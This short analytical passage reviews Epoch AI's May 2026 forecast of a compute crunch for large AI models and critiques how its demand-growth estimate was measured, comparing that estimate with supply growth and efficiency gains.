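Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a compute crunch was probably near if the trends continued, especially for agents' long requests. It expected tokens from the largest models to become more expensive, leading companies to keep those models for their most valuable work, such as programming, and everyday users to move to smaller models. Epoch AI didn't think these users would lose much, because small models improve fast enough to match today's best ones soon.

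With the high estimate of demand, this forecast requires only one year of tenfold growth, not three. The rationing and rising chip rental prices of 2026 fit the forecast well. But the price of large models' tokens fell instead of rising as predicted, and Ramp's customers kept buying the best models.

The estimate of demand growth is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI wanted to measure growth in demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, but its 10× figure came from counts that mix models of all sizes during a period of falling prices. It acknowledges both problems. Growth in search summaries and cheap open-weight models is weak evidence of how many people would pay for a very large model. If demand for large models at a constant price grew 5× a year, efficiency gains of 1.5× to 2× a year would keep the gap from widening. If demand grew 10× and supply only 2.5×, even the 3×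 gains that researchers have measured would fall short.
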